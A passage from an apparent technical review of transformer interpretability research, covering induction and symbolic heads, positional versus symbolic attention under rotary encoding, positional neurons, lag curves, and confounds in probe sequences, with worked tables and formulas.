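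The pattern classifier could transfer to new words even if the model had not inferred the rule from the examples. The three visible tokens of the last example narrow the choice from six patterns to two. For example, only AABA and AABB start with AAB. A classifier that detected only which of these three tokens matched could therefore be right half the time, compared with one in six by chance. The two accuracies are also not directly comparable, because the token classifier had a different number of possible answers and few examples of each.

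Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's vectors for the two vocabularies were arranged more similarly in the middle layers. But that comparison mixed patterns of three and four tokens, so length may account for some of the similarity. Their ablations measured performance on school mathematics problems, so they do not show whether the model uses the information the classifiers detected to complete patterns.

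### Learning ABA and ABB from scratch

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small only on ABA and ABB patterns. Each input had one complete example followed by a two-token query. In the trained model they analysed in most detail, three heads in an early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads. These heads attended from the third token to its earlier copy, and their output depended on the rule but hardly at all on which tokens were used.

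The model kept the two query tokens in separate subspaces of the residual stream, one for each role, rather than developing symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. It then appeared to rotate these subspaces depending on the rule, so that the correct token ended up where the unembedding could read it. Li and Webb supported this account with classifiers trained to identify the answer in ABA prompts, where it is always the token in role A, and tested on ABB prompts. Classifiers from layers 0 to 4 still picked the token in role A, while those from layer 7 onwards picked the correct answer.

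To test whether the model used the rule, Li and Webb calculated the average residual-stream vector at the third token for each rule. In a new ABA prompt, they changed the vector z at that position, in every layer, to

z − (average for ABA) + (average for ABB)

and made the opposite change in ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the model then gave the answer that the other rule would require. It depended heavily on the training data.

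| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever fill one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The models trained on 200 examples failed to generalise. Models with small vocabularies had low flip rates even though they answered new prompts correctly, so high accuracy did not show that they represented the rule in this form. Li and Webb think these models relied on simple token statistics. When tokens had fixed roles in training and swapped them in the test, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but those with a vocabulary of 10,000 did not. The comparison between two and ten rules is harder to interpret because the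 ten rules also had five tokens each instead of three.

The statistical solution was often temporary. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the full-size model had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy levelled off, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A much smaller model, with two layers and two heads per layer, already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy levelled off. Stopping the experiment at high accuracy would therefore have revealed different mechanisms in the two models.

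A network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs. The flip rate can therefore show that a network uses an internal representation of the rule, but not that attention heads compute it. The test was less specific in this network because it has no separate vector for each position, so Li and Webb had to change its entire hidden state. They trained their models on only one narrow task, and suggest that the later two kinds of head may form only with a greater variety of rules.

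### Attending to the odd item out

In longer patterns, a model can attend to a token that reveals the answer without needing that token to produce it. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, gave 17 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight patterns of eight tokens each, with the last token missing. In A A A B A A A, for example, the answer is B. Each prompt began with three solved examples of the same pattern, using other words. The researchers wanted to know whether the heads whose outputs resembled human brain activity on the same patterns were also the heads that mattered for the answer.

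They described each head by its attention from the end of the prompt to the seven visible tokens, and by how this attention changed across patterns. Two profiles stood out among the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B. Novelty heads attended to the token that appeared only once, such as the B in A A A B A A A. Repetition heads attended to repeated tokens. They are named for where they attend, unlike the repetition neurons found in looping text, which are named for becoming more active once text repeats.

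With a correlation of 0.5 as the cut-off, an average of 46.7% of all heads in a model matched the novelty profile and 17.5% matched the repetition profile. The novelty profile fits so many heads that it is unlikely to identify a specialised mechanism. Heads that score high on one profile also tend to score low on the other, with a correlation of −0.83 between the two scores.

A model could solve some of the patterns with shortcuts. In five of the eight, the only token that appears once is the correct answer. Always choosing that token would give 62.5% accuracy, and seven of the 17 models scored below that. Four of the patterns repeat a four-token block, as in A A A B A A A B and A B B C A B B C, so a model can solve them by copying the token four places back. Fresh tokens prevent copying from the solved examples, but not from earlier in the query.

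Pinier and colleagues then removed heads in order of their score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. They ranked heads by the two profiles and by three other measures, which identify function-vector, concept and brain-aligned heads. Function-vector heads raise the probability of the correct answer when patched into a scrambled prompt. Concept heads produce similar outputs for the same pattern in English words, German words and symbols. Brain-aligned heads produce outputs that resemble the human recordings.

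| Heads removed first | Peak accuracy loss beyond random removal | Heads removed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain-aligned heads | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition heads | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty heads | At most 0.3 points | – |

Over most of the range, removing novelty heads reduced accuracy less than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%. A head can therefore attend to the odd item out, even when that item is the answer, while the model computes the answer by other means.

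Some novelty heads may still contribute to the model's answers. The random heads were not matched by layer, so part of the difference may come from the heads' positions in the network. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers as the strongest repetition heads. Accuracy fell by 15 points, compared with 5.5 points when they removed 130 repetition heads. Function-vector heads also tended to attend to the odd item in the five patterns where that item is the answer, so this attention does not show whether a head matters.

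Repetition heads seemed like they might produce the model's representation of the abstract pattern, because they tended to have high concept scores and were in similar layers to the concept heads. If so, removing them should have damaged the pattern information in later concept heads. But with the 130 repetition heads removed, a classifier that read the outputs of those later heads still identified the pattern in every prompt. The classifier was equally accurate with novelty heads or random heads removed, so the test may have been too easy to detect partial damage. A finer measure, which compared how the concept heads arranged the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended prompts, rose from 0.401 to 0.427 without the repetition heads and fell by 0.060 without the novelty heads. The repetition heads seem to help the model answer without supplying its representation of the pattern, although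 Pinier and colleagues tested this in only one model.

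## Telling responses to position from responses to content

A head may attend to a token because of what the token is or because of where it stands, and a single sequence rarely shows which. One remedy is to average over many random sequences. Suppose, as a simplification, that the attention score between positions i and j is the sum of two parts:

s(i, j) = c(i, j) + p(i − j)

Here c depends only on the two tokens and p only on the distance between them. If a researcher keeps drawing new random tokens, any pair of tokens is equally likely at any pair of positions, so c has the same average everywhere. Averaging therefore leaves p plus a constant. For a previous-token head, this average has a sharp peak at a distance of one, and for a head that favours nearby tokens, it falls gradually with distance. The method also works for output probabilities. Models give common tokens a higher probability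 whatever the context, and Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that averaging makes this tendency equal at every position but does not remove it.

Averaging over many sequences hides any response to content that has no fixed position. Suppose each sequence has 100 tokens, one of which is a comma in a random position, and a head puts all its attention on the comma. Each position then receives an average weight of 0.01, the same as from a head that attends evenly. But responses to repeated tokens remain in the average when the researcher fixes where the repeats occur, as in a repeated-block sequence.

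### Swapping the earlier tokens

A more direct test keeps the tokens and changes their order. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, use this idea to define positional and symbolic attention. Let s(x, j) be the attention score that the last token gives to a key vector x at position j. A head acts positionally on an input if reordering the earlier vectors leaves the score at each position unchanged. Since a reordering can put any vector anywhere, this means that for any two earlier vectors x and y

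s(x, j) = s(y, j)

A head acts symbolically if each vector keeps its score wherever it goes, so that for any two earlier positions j and k

s(x, j) = s(x, k)

Both definitions describe how a head behaves on a particular input. In a run of one repeated token, for example, each head's key vectors in the first layer of a model like Llama are identical before the position encoding is applied, so every head in that layer acts positionally, regardless of how it behaves on other text.

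To measure this in a trained model, Urrutia and colleagues record how much attention the last token gives to each block of the text. They swap two blocks, run the model again and record the attention at the same two places. They then compare the new pair of weights with the old pair, and with the old pair in reverse order, using the cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Attention weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The positional score is the similarity to the old pair, and the symbolic score is the similarity to the reversed pair. The researchers repeat this for other swaps and average the results, counting swaps more heavily when the blocks received very different amounts of attention.

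Take the tokens A B C followed by a last token Q, and swap A and C. With invented weights, four heads might respond like this (the rest of the weight stays on Q):

| Head | Weights on positions 1–3 in A B C Q | Weights on positions 1–3 in C B A Q | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Symbolic | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
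| Mixed | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Uniform | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only positions 1 and 3 count for this swap. For the symbolic head, the old pair is (0.60, 0.10) and the new pair is (0.10, 0.60), so the positional score is (0.06 + 0.06) / 0.37 = 0.32. The full score also includes the swaps of A with B and of B with C. Each swap has a weight proportional to exp(|difference in attention| / τ), where τ is a constant chosen by the researcher. With τ = 0.1, the three swaps have weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the symbolic head's overall positional score is about 0.40.

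A perfectly symbolic head can therefore have a positional score well above zero, so either score is hard to interpret without the other. If the head's attention on A and C were 0.35 and 0.25, its positional score after the swap would be 0.95.

Uniform attention passes both tests because there is no peak that could either move or stay. The converse also holds. If a head is both positional and symbolic, replacing xⱼ with xₖ at position j leaves the score unchanged, and so does moving xₖ from position j to position k:

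s(xⱼ, j) = s(xₖ, j) = s(xₖ, k)

All the scores are therefore equal, and the softmax spreads attention evenly over the earlier tokens. Urrutia and colleagues prove an approximate version, in which the variance of the scores is at most the mean squared change in score from replacing the vector at a position, plus the mean squared change from moving a vector to a different position.

The definitions involve reordering key vectors inside one layer, but the measurement reorders text, so a researcher who swaps single tokens could mislabel an induction head. In A B C D A, an induction head attends to B at position 2. If the researcher swaps the tokens B and D, the sequence becomes A D C B A and the head attends to D, which is now at position 2, so the head looks positional. If the researcher instead swaps the pairs A B and C D, the sequence becomes C D A B A and the head follows B to position 4,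 so it looks symbolic. Under the definition it is symbolic, because the information that the previous token was A is part of the key vector and moves with it. Urrutia and colleagues swapped whole lines of text, which should keep such pairs together.

### Rotary position encoding

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to models from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families. Each prompt contained 256 lines such as "Alice likes the color Red" and ended with a question about one person's colour. In Gemma-2-2B, heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers more symbolic. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question concerned the first line, but positional behaviour gradually took over as the relevant line moved towards the end. A head labelled positional or symbolic on one prompt may therefore behave differently on another.

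These models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query arrow and a key arrow depends on the angle between them, so it also depends on how far apart the tokens are. Each pair turns at a different speed. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 128 pairs per head, the fastest pair turns about 57 degrees per token, so its contribution changes greatly from one token to the next. The slowest turns only about 6 degrees over 1,000 tokens, so its contribution changes little over that distance.

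The attention score is a sum over all pairs, so the researchers could test each pair as if it were a separate head. Slow pairs behaved symbolically, while moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. In some heads, the fastest pairs scored high on both measures and had nearly uniform attention.

To test whether rotation speed causes the behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a single head and a single rotation speed. One task was to output the symbol at a stated position, and the other was to find the entry that contained a stated symbol. Models with slow rotation failed at the position task, and models with fast rotation failed at the symbol task. Accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle of the sequence when rotation was too slow for the position task, and highest for those answers when rotation was too fast for the symbol task.

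### Longer sequences

Whether a model's heads are positional or symbolic also affects how well it handles inputs longer than those it was trained on. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained 12-layer transformers with one head per layer on two tasks. In the number task, a 2 means "go back two places", and the jumps continue until they reach a letter, which is the answer. In the letter task, each token is a pair such as GD, whose second letter points to an earlier pair that begins with D. Both tasks used sequences of 17 tokens and required up to four jumps.

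At the start of training, every head had high positional and symbolic scores, as expected from nearly uniform attention. The scores then diverged, and accuracy peaked only when the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed both kinds, because positional heads made the jumps and symbolic heads carried the retrieved letter through the remaining layers.

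The researchers then lengthened the sequences by adding tokens before the part that contained the answer, so the models could ignore the additions. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 50 times the training length. The model trained on the number task barely generalised to longer sequences.

Their explanation concerns the gap between the highest and second-highest attention scores. For an idealised positional head with one rotation speed, the gap in a sequence of n tokens is at most

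2π² / n²

This is because the head has to distinguish n positions by their angles on a circle. At any rotation speed, some distance of at most n tokens brings the arrow back to within 2π/n of its starting angle, so a wrong position can score almost as high as the right one. The gap between the two scores can be at most about 0.07 for 17 tokens and 0.00003 for 850. An idealised symbolic head that doesn't rotate can keep a gap of 0.29 between eight letters at any length. Trained heads combine many speeds, so these limits do not apply to them directly, but the accuracy of the two trained models fell in a similar way.

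The 2026 paper also reports results on one-jump versions of both tasks for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning. At 100 tokens, every model scored above 65% on the letter task and below 10% on the number task. This fits the theory, but nobody measured the heads of these closed models. The number task also requires a model to count back many places, and models may count badly for reasons that have little to do with rotation.

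### Positional neurons and token detectors

Neurons can also respond to position or content. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), an early study of this, examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. It compared neuron activity across very different kinds of text (Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and program code) instead of shuffling tokens. A neuron that is active at the same positions in all of them is unlikely to be responding to content.

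Neurons in OPT output exactly zero unless they are active, so it is easy to record how often each one is on. Let f(p) be the share of texts in which a neuron is active at position p, and let f be its average over all T positions. The mutual information between activity and position is

I = (1/T) Σ [ f(p) log(f(p)/f) + (1 − f(p)) log((1 − f(p))/(1 − f)) ]

where the sum covers all positions. It is 0 for a neuron that is equally active everywhere, and log 2, or about 0.69, for one that is always on in the first half of the context and always off in the second. Voita and colleagues labelled neurons above 0.05 as positional.

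Some of these neurons oscillated, switching on and off at regular intervals. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of them had similar ranges, each shifted from the next, and together they covered all 2,048 positions. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had no oscillating neurons. Their positional neurons had broader patterns, such as being active only before a certain position. A 125-million-parameter model trained without any position encoding also developed positional neurons, but none that oscillated.

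The cut-off misses neurons that respond to only a few positions. A neuron that is always on at the first four positions and off at the other 2,044 depends entirely on position, but its mutual information with position is only about 0.014.

Token detectors were at the other extreme, responding to between one and five tokens regardless of what came before. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 of them, all in the first half of its layers. Most detected variants of a single word. One responded to "weather", with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and raised the logits of "conditions" and "patterns" while lowering those of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors wrote a vector pointing away from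 the tokens they detected.

These results are now dated. OPT adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token embeddings, which rotary models don't do, and Voita and colleagues recorded activity without ablating anything. Later studies of other models have intervened on neurons, and one of them, by Yona and colleagues, shows how activity on ordinary text can mislead. There, the sink neurons they described look positional because they respond to the first token, but they also fire late in a long run of repeated tokens.

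### Lag curves

A lag curve shows how a model responds to the neighbours of a repeated token. The researcher gives the model a list of unrelated words, repeats one of them, and plots the attention or output probability for each word against its lag, which is its position relative to the earlier occurrence of the repeated word. That occurrence is at lag 0, the word after it at +1 and the word before it at −1. A duplicate-token head should peak at 0 and an induction head at +1.

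Li and colleagues plotted such a curve for head 5.1 of GPT-2 small, often written L5H1, which had the model's highest induction score. They used a repeated block of random tokens and averaged over all its positions. Average attention scores were higher within two places of the earlier occurrence than four or more places away, and higher at positive lags than at negative ones. These are scores before the softmax, so a head with a gently sloping curve can still have very concentrated attention.

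The curve resembles one from research on human memory. When people study a list of words and then recall them in any order, they tend to follow one word with a neighbour from the list, and more often with the next word than with the previous one. Li and colleagues compared the heads with an established account of this, the context maintenance and retrieval model. It stores each word together with a context that changes gradually:

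tᵢ = ρ tᵢ₋₁ + β cᵢ

Here tᵢ is the context after word i, cᵢ is what the word adds to it, β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the vector's length at 1. Neighbouring words share much of their context, so recalling one makes the others easier to recall. The researchers fitted four parameters to each head's curve. For the 20 strongest induction heads across 12 language models, the mean squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters.

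This analogy compares two curves, one describing which words people say and the other a head's attention scores, and similar shapes do not imply a similar mechanism. The memory model also fitted a duplicate-token head whose attention peaked at lag 0, so a good fit does not even show that a head is an induction head. Removing the best-fitting 10% of heads usually reduced language models' ability to use earlier context more than removing random heads did, but Li and colleagues caution that some other property of those heads may be responsible.

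In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models a list of 500 common English words and then repeated the 251st. They averaged the probability of each word coming next over 5,000 random orders of the list. In five models, the probability clearly peaked at lag +1, the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. The base version of Mistral-7B peaked at lag 0, the repeated word itself, and both versions of Llama-3.1-8B had only a slight rise at +1. People also favour lags such as −1 and +2, but the models gave words at those lags probabilities close to those of distant words. Llama, Mistral and Gemma showed a slight recency effect, with higher probabilities for words at the end of the list. Because the repeated word was always the 251st, the word after it was always 249 places before the repeat. The curve alone therefore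 does not rule out that the models followed a rule based on that fixed distance.

### Removing heads from the lag curve

To test whether induction heads cause the peak, the researchers removed the 100 heads with the highest induction scores. As a control, they removed 100 random heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability of the word at lag +1, in per cent. For the instruction-tuned models, the "before" figure is the probability with one random head removed, which is the closest published figure to that of the intact model.

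| Model | Before | 100 top induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 7.13 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 4.37 | 1.42 | 6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
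| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.44 |

Most of these probabilities are tiny. Guessing uniformly among the 500 words would give each one 0.2%, and even base Qwen's clear peak was below that. One repeated word after a long list is evidently a weak cue, and most of the probability goes to words outside the list.

Removing the top induction heads lowered the peak in every model, though hardly at all in Llama, where it was already small. Removing random heads raised the peak in seven of the eight models. The exception was base Gemma, which had the highest peak to begin with. It lost 97% of that peak without the induction heads and 93% without the random ones, so the ablation hardly distinguishes the two groups in this model. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that the peak rose in the other models because some of the other heads normally work against copying. It may also have risen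 because losing 100 heads disrupts a model's usual predictions and moves probability towards words it has just seen. The recency effect tended to grow after both kinds of ablation, which fits this explanation.

Two details in the published figures are reasons for caution. In all four base models, removing 300 random heads gave exactly the same probabilities as removing 200, which seems unlikely if another 100 heads were really removed. The induction scores are also surprisingly high. The average over all heads of the instruction-tuned Llama is 0.31, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, while uniform attention would give about 0.0007 with the 1,000-token blocks used. It seems very unlikely that nearly every head in the model is a strong induction head, so the scores may not be on the scale that the paper's formula implies. It is unclear how this affects the ranking of heads.

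Effects were larger when the prompt demonstrated the task by example. It showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last list. The instruction-tuned Llama went from one letter to the correct next one with a probability of 0.98. Removing the top 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. This contrast did not hold when 100 heads were removed. Llama's probability was then 0.12 without induction heads and 0.21 without random ones, and the instruction-tuned Qwen's was 0.25 without induction heads and 0 without random ones. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task.

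### Choosing among several earlier occurrences

If a token has occurred several times, an induction head can attend to any of the tokens that came right after it. In their 2025 experiments, Bajaj and colleagues repeated one token at regular intervals among random tokens, ended the prompt with the same token, and measured the probability of each token that had followed it. They tested four instruction-tuned transformers and three models that are partly or wholly recurrent. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, which are state-space models, have no attention heads and compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. RecurrentGemma combines a similar kind of recurrence with attention to recent tokens.

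All seven models gave the followers a higher probability than the tokens around them, so this response does not require attention. The models differed in which occurrences they favoured. Mistral favoured late ones (a recency effect), Falcon-Mamba favoured early ones (a primacy effect), and RecurrentGemma favoured both ends over the middle. Gemma's preference moved from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions grew. No pattern separated the transformers from the other models.

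In 13 of 16 comparisons, removing up to 100 induction heads from the transformers lowered the average probability of the followers more than removing random heads did, but the largest difference was only 0.02 percentage points. In the other three models, the researchers removed channels, which are single dimensions of the internal state's output. Removing 5% of Mamba's channels cut the response by 98%, compared with 6% for random channels. The selection method partly explains that contrast, because the researchers chose the channels by how strongly each one affected the probability of the correct token.

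A cue can also indicate which occurrence of a repeated token is relevant. In another experiment, the repeated token A appeared in five triples such as X A M and B A H, with 200 random tokens between them, and the prompt ended with X A. The four transformers and RecurrentGemma usually gave M the highest probability, while Mamba and Falcon-Mamba did so less reliably. Smaller peaks at H and the other third tokens show that matching A alone still had some influence. Removing induction heads often spread the probability more evenly over the five candidates.

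These are preferences of whole models. A model's output combines the effects of many heads, so a model that favours late occurrences might contain some heads that favour early ones. Tests with abstract patterns give some evidence about individual heads. In Llama-3-70B, the symbolic induction heads attended more sharply to the second of two examples than to the first. This shows recency in one kind of head, but not how standard induction heads within a model differ.

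The work on rotary encoding suggests one way in which they could differ. In a further task, Urrutia and colleagues asked a one-layer, one-head transformer to find the most recent of several matching entries. They proved that a simple head can't do this if it is purely positional or purely symbolic. A model with one rotation speed failed, but one with two pairs of numbers succeeded when the first pair did not rotate and the second rotated slowly. Roughly, the score was then

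s = (match between the tokens) + cos(θ × distance)

where θ is the second pair's angle per token. With a small θ, the cosine falls steadily as distance grows, so the nearest match wins. With a larger θ, it rises again further back, and an older match can win. Two induction heads that recognise the same tokens could therefore choose different occurrences because they rely on different rotation speeds. To check this in a large model, a researcher would have to compare each head's attention to the follower of every occurrence, and vary the spacing between them.

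## When simple properties of the input explain the response

Using random tokens removes grammar and meaning from a probe input but leaves simpler regularities, such as a constant distance between copies or a small set of recurring tokens. A component that responds to one of these regularities can look just like an induction head or a pattern detector. In most cases, a researcher can build a sequence for which the two explanations predict different responses.

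### A fixed distance

When every block has the same length N, as it usually does, a head that always attends N − 1 places back gets a perfect induction score without comparing any tokens. Adding copies doesn't solve the problem, since with four copies of a 25-token block, a head that always attends 24 places back still attends to a correct position every time.

Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, measured how well a rule that copies from a fixed distance can do. Their sequences had 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 128, and each contained a random block and one copy of it. The rule scored 1.000 when the block length was constant. The best fixed distance scored only 0.065 when they drew the length at random from 24 to 48 and put the block at a random place in the sequence, compared with 0.0078 for guessing.

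The remaining 0.065 is about what one would expect. With 25 possible lengths, any one distance is right for one sequence in 25. Long blocks also count for more because they contain more scored tokens. A rule that fits only the longest blocks would be right about 5% of the time, and chance matches elsewhere would add almost 1 percentage point.

Inserting a random number of filler tokens between the copies also makes the distance between them vary. This has the advantage of keeping the block length, and therefore the number of tokens to choose from, the same.

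In their standard induction test, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, draw the length of the repeated segment uniformly from 8 to 20, so the correct position is between 7 and 19 places back. They average the score over 100 sequences. If a head's attention depends only on distance, its weights on those 13 distances add up to at most 1, so its average score can be no higher than 1/13, or about 0.08. The induction heads they tracked in small Pythia models reached 0.4 to 0.5, far too high for a head that attends only by distance.

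How likely a model is to learn such a rule depends on its training data. In ordinary text, names and phrases recur at irregular distances, so attending exactly 49 tokens back would rarely improve a prediction. A rule with a short fixed distance is more plausible. A previous-token head always attends one token back, and web text contains some strings with a short, constant period, such as "AczgAczgAczg", which Chen and colleagues found in Pythia's training data.

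The risk that a component is only copying from a fixed distance back is greatest in small models trained on artificial sequences. The tiny transformers trained on a six-letter block written four times could have predicted every letter after the first block by copying from six places back. In a large model trained on text, such a rule is unlikely to explain a high score on 50-token blocks. Elhage and colleagues also saw their induction heads attend to earlier uses of names in *Harry Potter*, where the distances vary. But varying the distance between repeats in the test takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to rely on this argument instead.

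### Tokens that are merely present

Researchers sometimes measure induction by how much better a model predicts the second copy of a block than the first. Suppose the block consists of 50 different tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In the first copy, a model can do little better than assign every token in the vocabulary equal probability, which gives a loss of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms). In the second copy, a model that assigns a probability of 1/50 to each token in the block has a loss of ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats. Its loss falls by almost two thirds even though it makes no use of the order of the tokens.

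It could do even better by ruling out tokens that have already appeared in the second copy. When k tokens remain, the loss is ln k, and the average over the copy is

(ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln 50) / 50 ≈ 3.0 nats

Only a loss clearly below 3 nats requires information about order. A model that used induction to give each correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats.

Shuffling the second copy distinguishes between the two explanations. A model that only raises the probability of tokens it has seen does equally well on the shuffled copy, but one that relies on induction does much worse because it confidently predicts the tokens that came next in the first copy, and the order has changed. The difference in loss between the intact and the shuffled copy therefore reflects the use of order.

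The same problem can affect measurements of a single head. A head that attends to the whole context may raise the probability of every token in it, including the correct next one. Such a head gets a low induction score because its attention is spread over many positions, but it can still do well on some scores based on logits. In the study of sycophancy described earlier, the copying score compares the correct token with 512 tokens that don't occur in the sequence, so a head that raised every token in the block could score well. Comparing the correct token with the other tokens in the block would exclude such a head. This error was less likely to affect the study's labels, because they also required a high induction score.

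### Tokens that a neuron recognises

Sequences built from only two tokens have a different weakness. In A B A B A B, a neuron that detects A is active at every other position, so it resembles a neuron that detects alternation. This is a realistic concern because the largest OPT model contains more than 5,000 neurons that respond to only a few particular tokens. A neuron that is active at odd positions would also produce the same response. The table shows where each kind of neuron would be active, using an idealised alternation detector that fires when the current token matches the one two places back and differs from the previous one.

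| Sequence | Detector of A | Odd-position neuron | Alternation detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B A B A B A | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| C D C D C D | None | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| A A B B A A | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | None |

Swapping the two tokens shifts the token detector's response but not the odd-position neuron's. With a new pair of tokens, the token detector stops responding. The last sequence keeps the original two tokens but no longer alternates them, and only the alternation detector stops responding.

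Averaging over many random token pairs usually rules out a neuron that only detects one particular token, because that token rarely appears. Averaging works less well when the tokens come from a narrow pool. If A is always a noun and B always a verb, a neuron that detects nouns will appear to follow the pattern in every sequence. To prevent this, each token should appear equally often as A and as B.

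Token recognition is a weaker objection to the evidence for induction heads than to the evidence for neurons and learned features, many of which do respond to single tokens. A repeated-block test uses new random tokens in each sequence, and the correct position to attend to depends on which token came before it. A head that always attends to a particular word would therefore rarely attend to the correct position.

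### Counts within the context

A token can also become more likely because it is frequent in the context, or because it has often followed the current token there. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied how models come to use these frequencies. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence came from a new chain with random transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context.

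The models first gave every token the same probability. They then predicted tokens according to how often they appeared in the context, and later switched quite suddenly to counting which tokens had followed the current token.

The two kinds of count can favour different tokens. In A B A B A C A, four of the seven tokens are A, so frequency favours A. But A has been followed twice by B and once by C, so the pair counts favour B. If there are k possible tokens and all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance, the best estimate from pair counts is

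P(next token is j) = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where i is the current token, cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i, and Nᵢ is the number of times anything has followed i. With three possible tokens, this gives B a probability of 3/6, C 2/6 and A 1/6.

In the trained models, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. This is the two-head induction circuit, except that the second layer divides its attention among several tokens. Edelman and colleagues call it a statistical induction head. Its output depends on how often each token has followed the current one. A repeated block of different tokens cannot test for this dependence, because every pair in the block has occurred exactly once.

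Relying on token frequency seems to delay the pair-counting strategy that models learn later. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that frequency was no longer useful, the models learned to count pairs sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain. An early improvement on repeated tokens may therefore come from the model's use of frequency, before any induction head has formed.

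They also found that the first layer went through a stage of favouring odd distances, although only attending one place back was clearly useful. An alternating sequence would not expose this partly trained head, because in A B A B A B, attending any odd number of places back retrieves the same token as attending one place back.

### Matching longer contexts

Some heads match more than the current token. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on sets of strings from random finite automata, machines that move between a limited number of states and produce a symbol at each step. As with the Markov chains, the model had to work out the rules from examples in the context.

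In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token, which together could give each position information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current pair, so in A B C … A B it attended to C. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head. It did not seem to prefer tokens produced from the same state of the automaton, a preference one might expect if the model had reconstructed the automaton.

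They also compared the models' predictions with those of simpler methods, using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The table gives the distances for a 12-layer transformer.

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| Counts of one, two and three tokens, combined by a small trained network | 0.16 |
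| Three-token counts | 0.21 |
| An algorithm that tries to infer the automaton | 0.31 |
| The true probabilities | 0.36 |

A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to those from two-token counts (a distance of 0.20) than to those from three-token counts (0.25). The larger model therefore seems to use longer contexts, but also to combine several lengths. A small distance alone doesn't show that the model computes these counts, since different methods can make similar predictions. The attention pattern of the layer-5 head makes the counting explanation more plausible.

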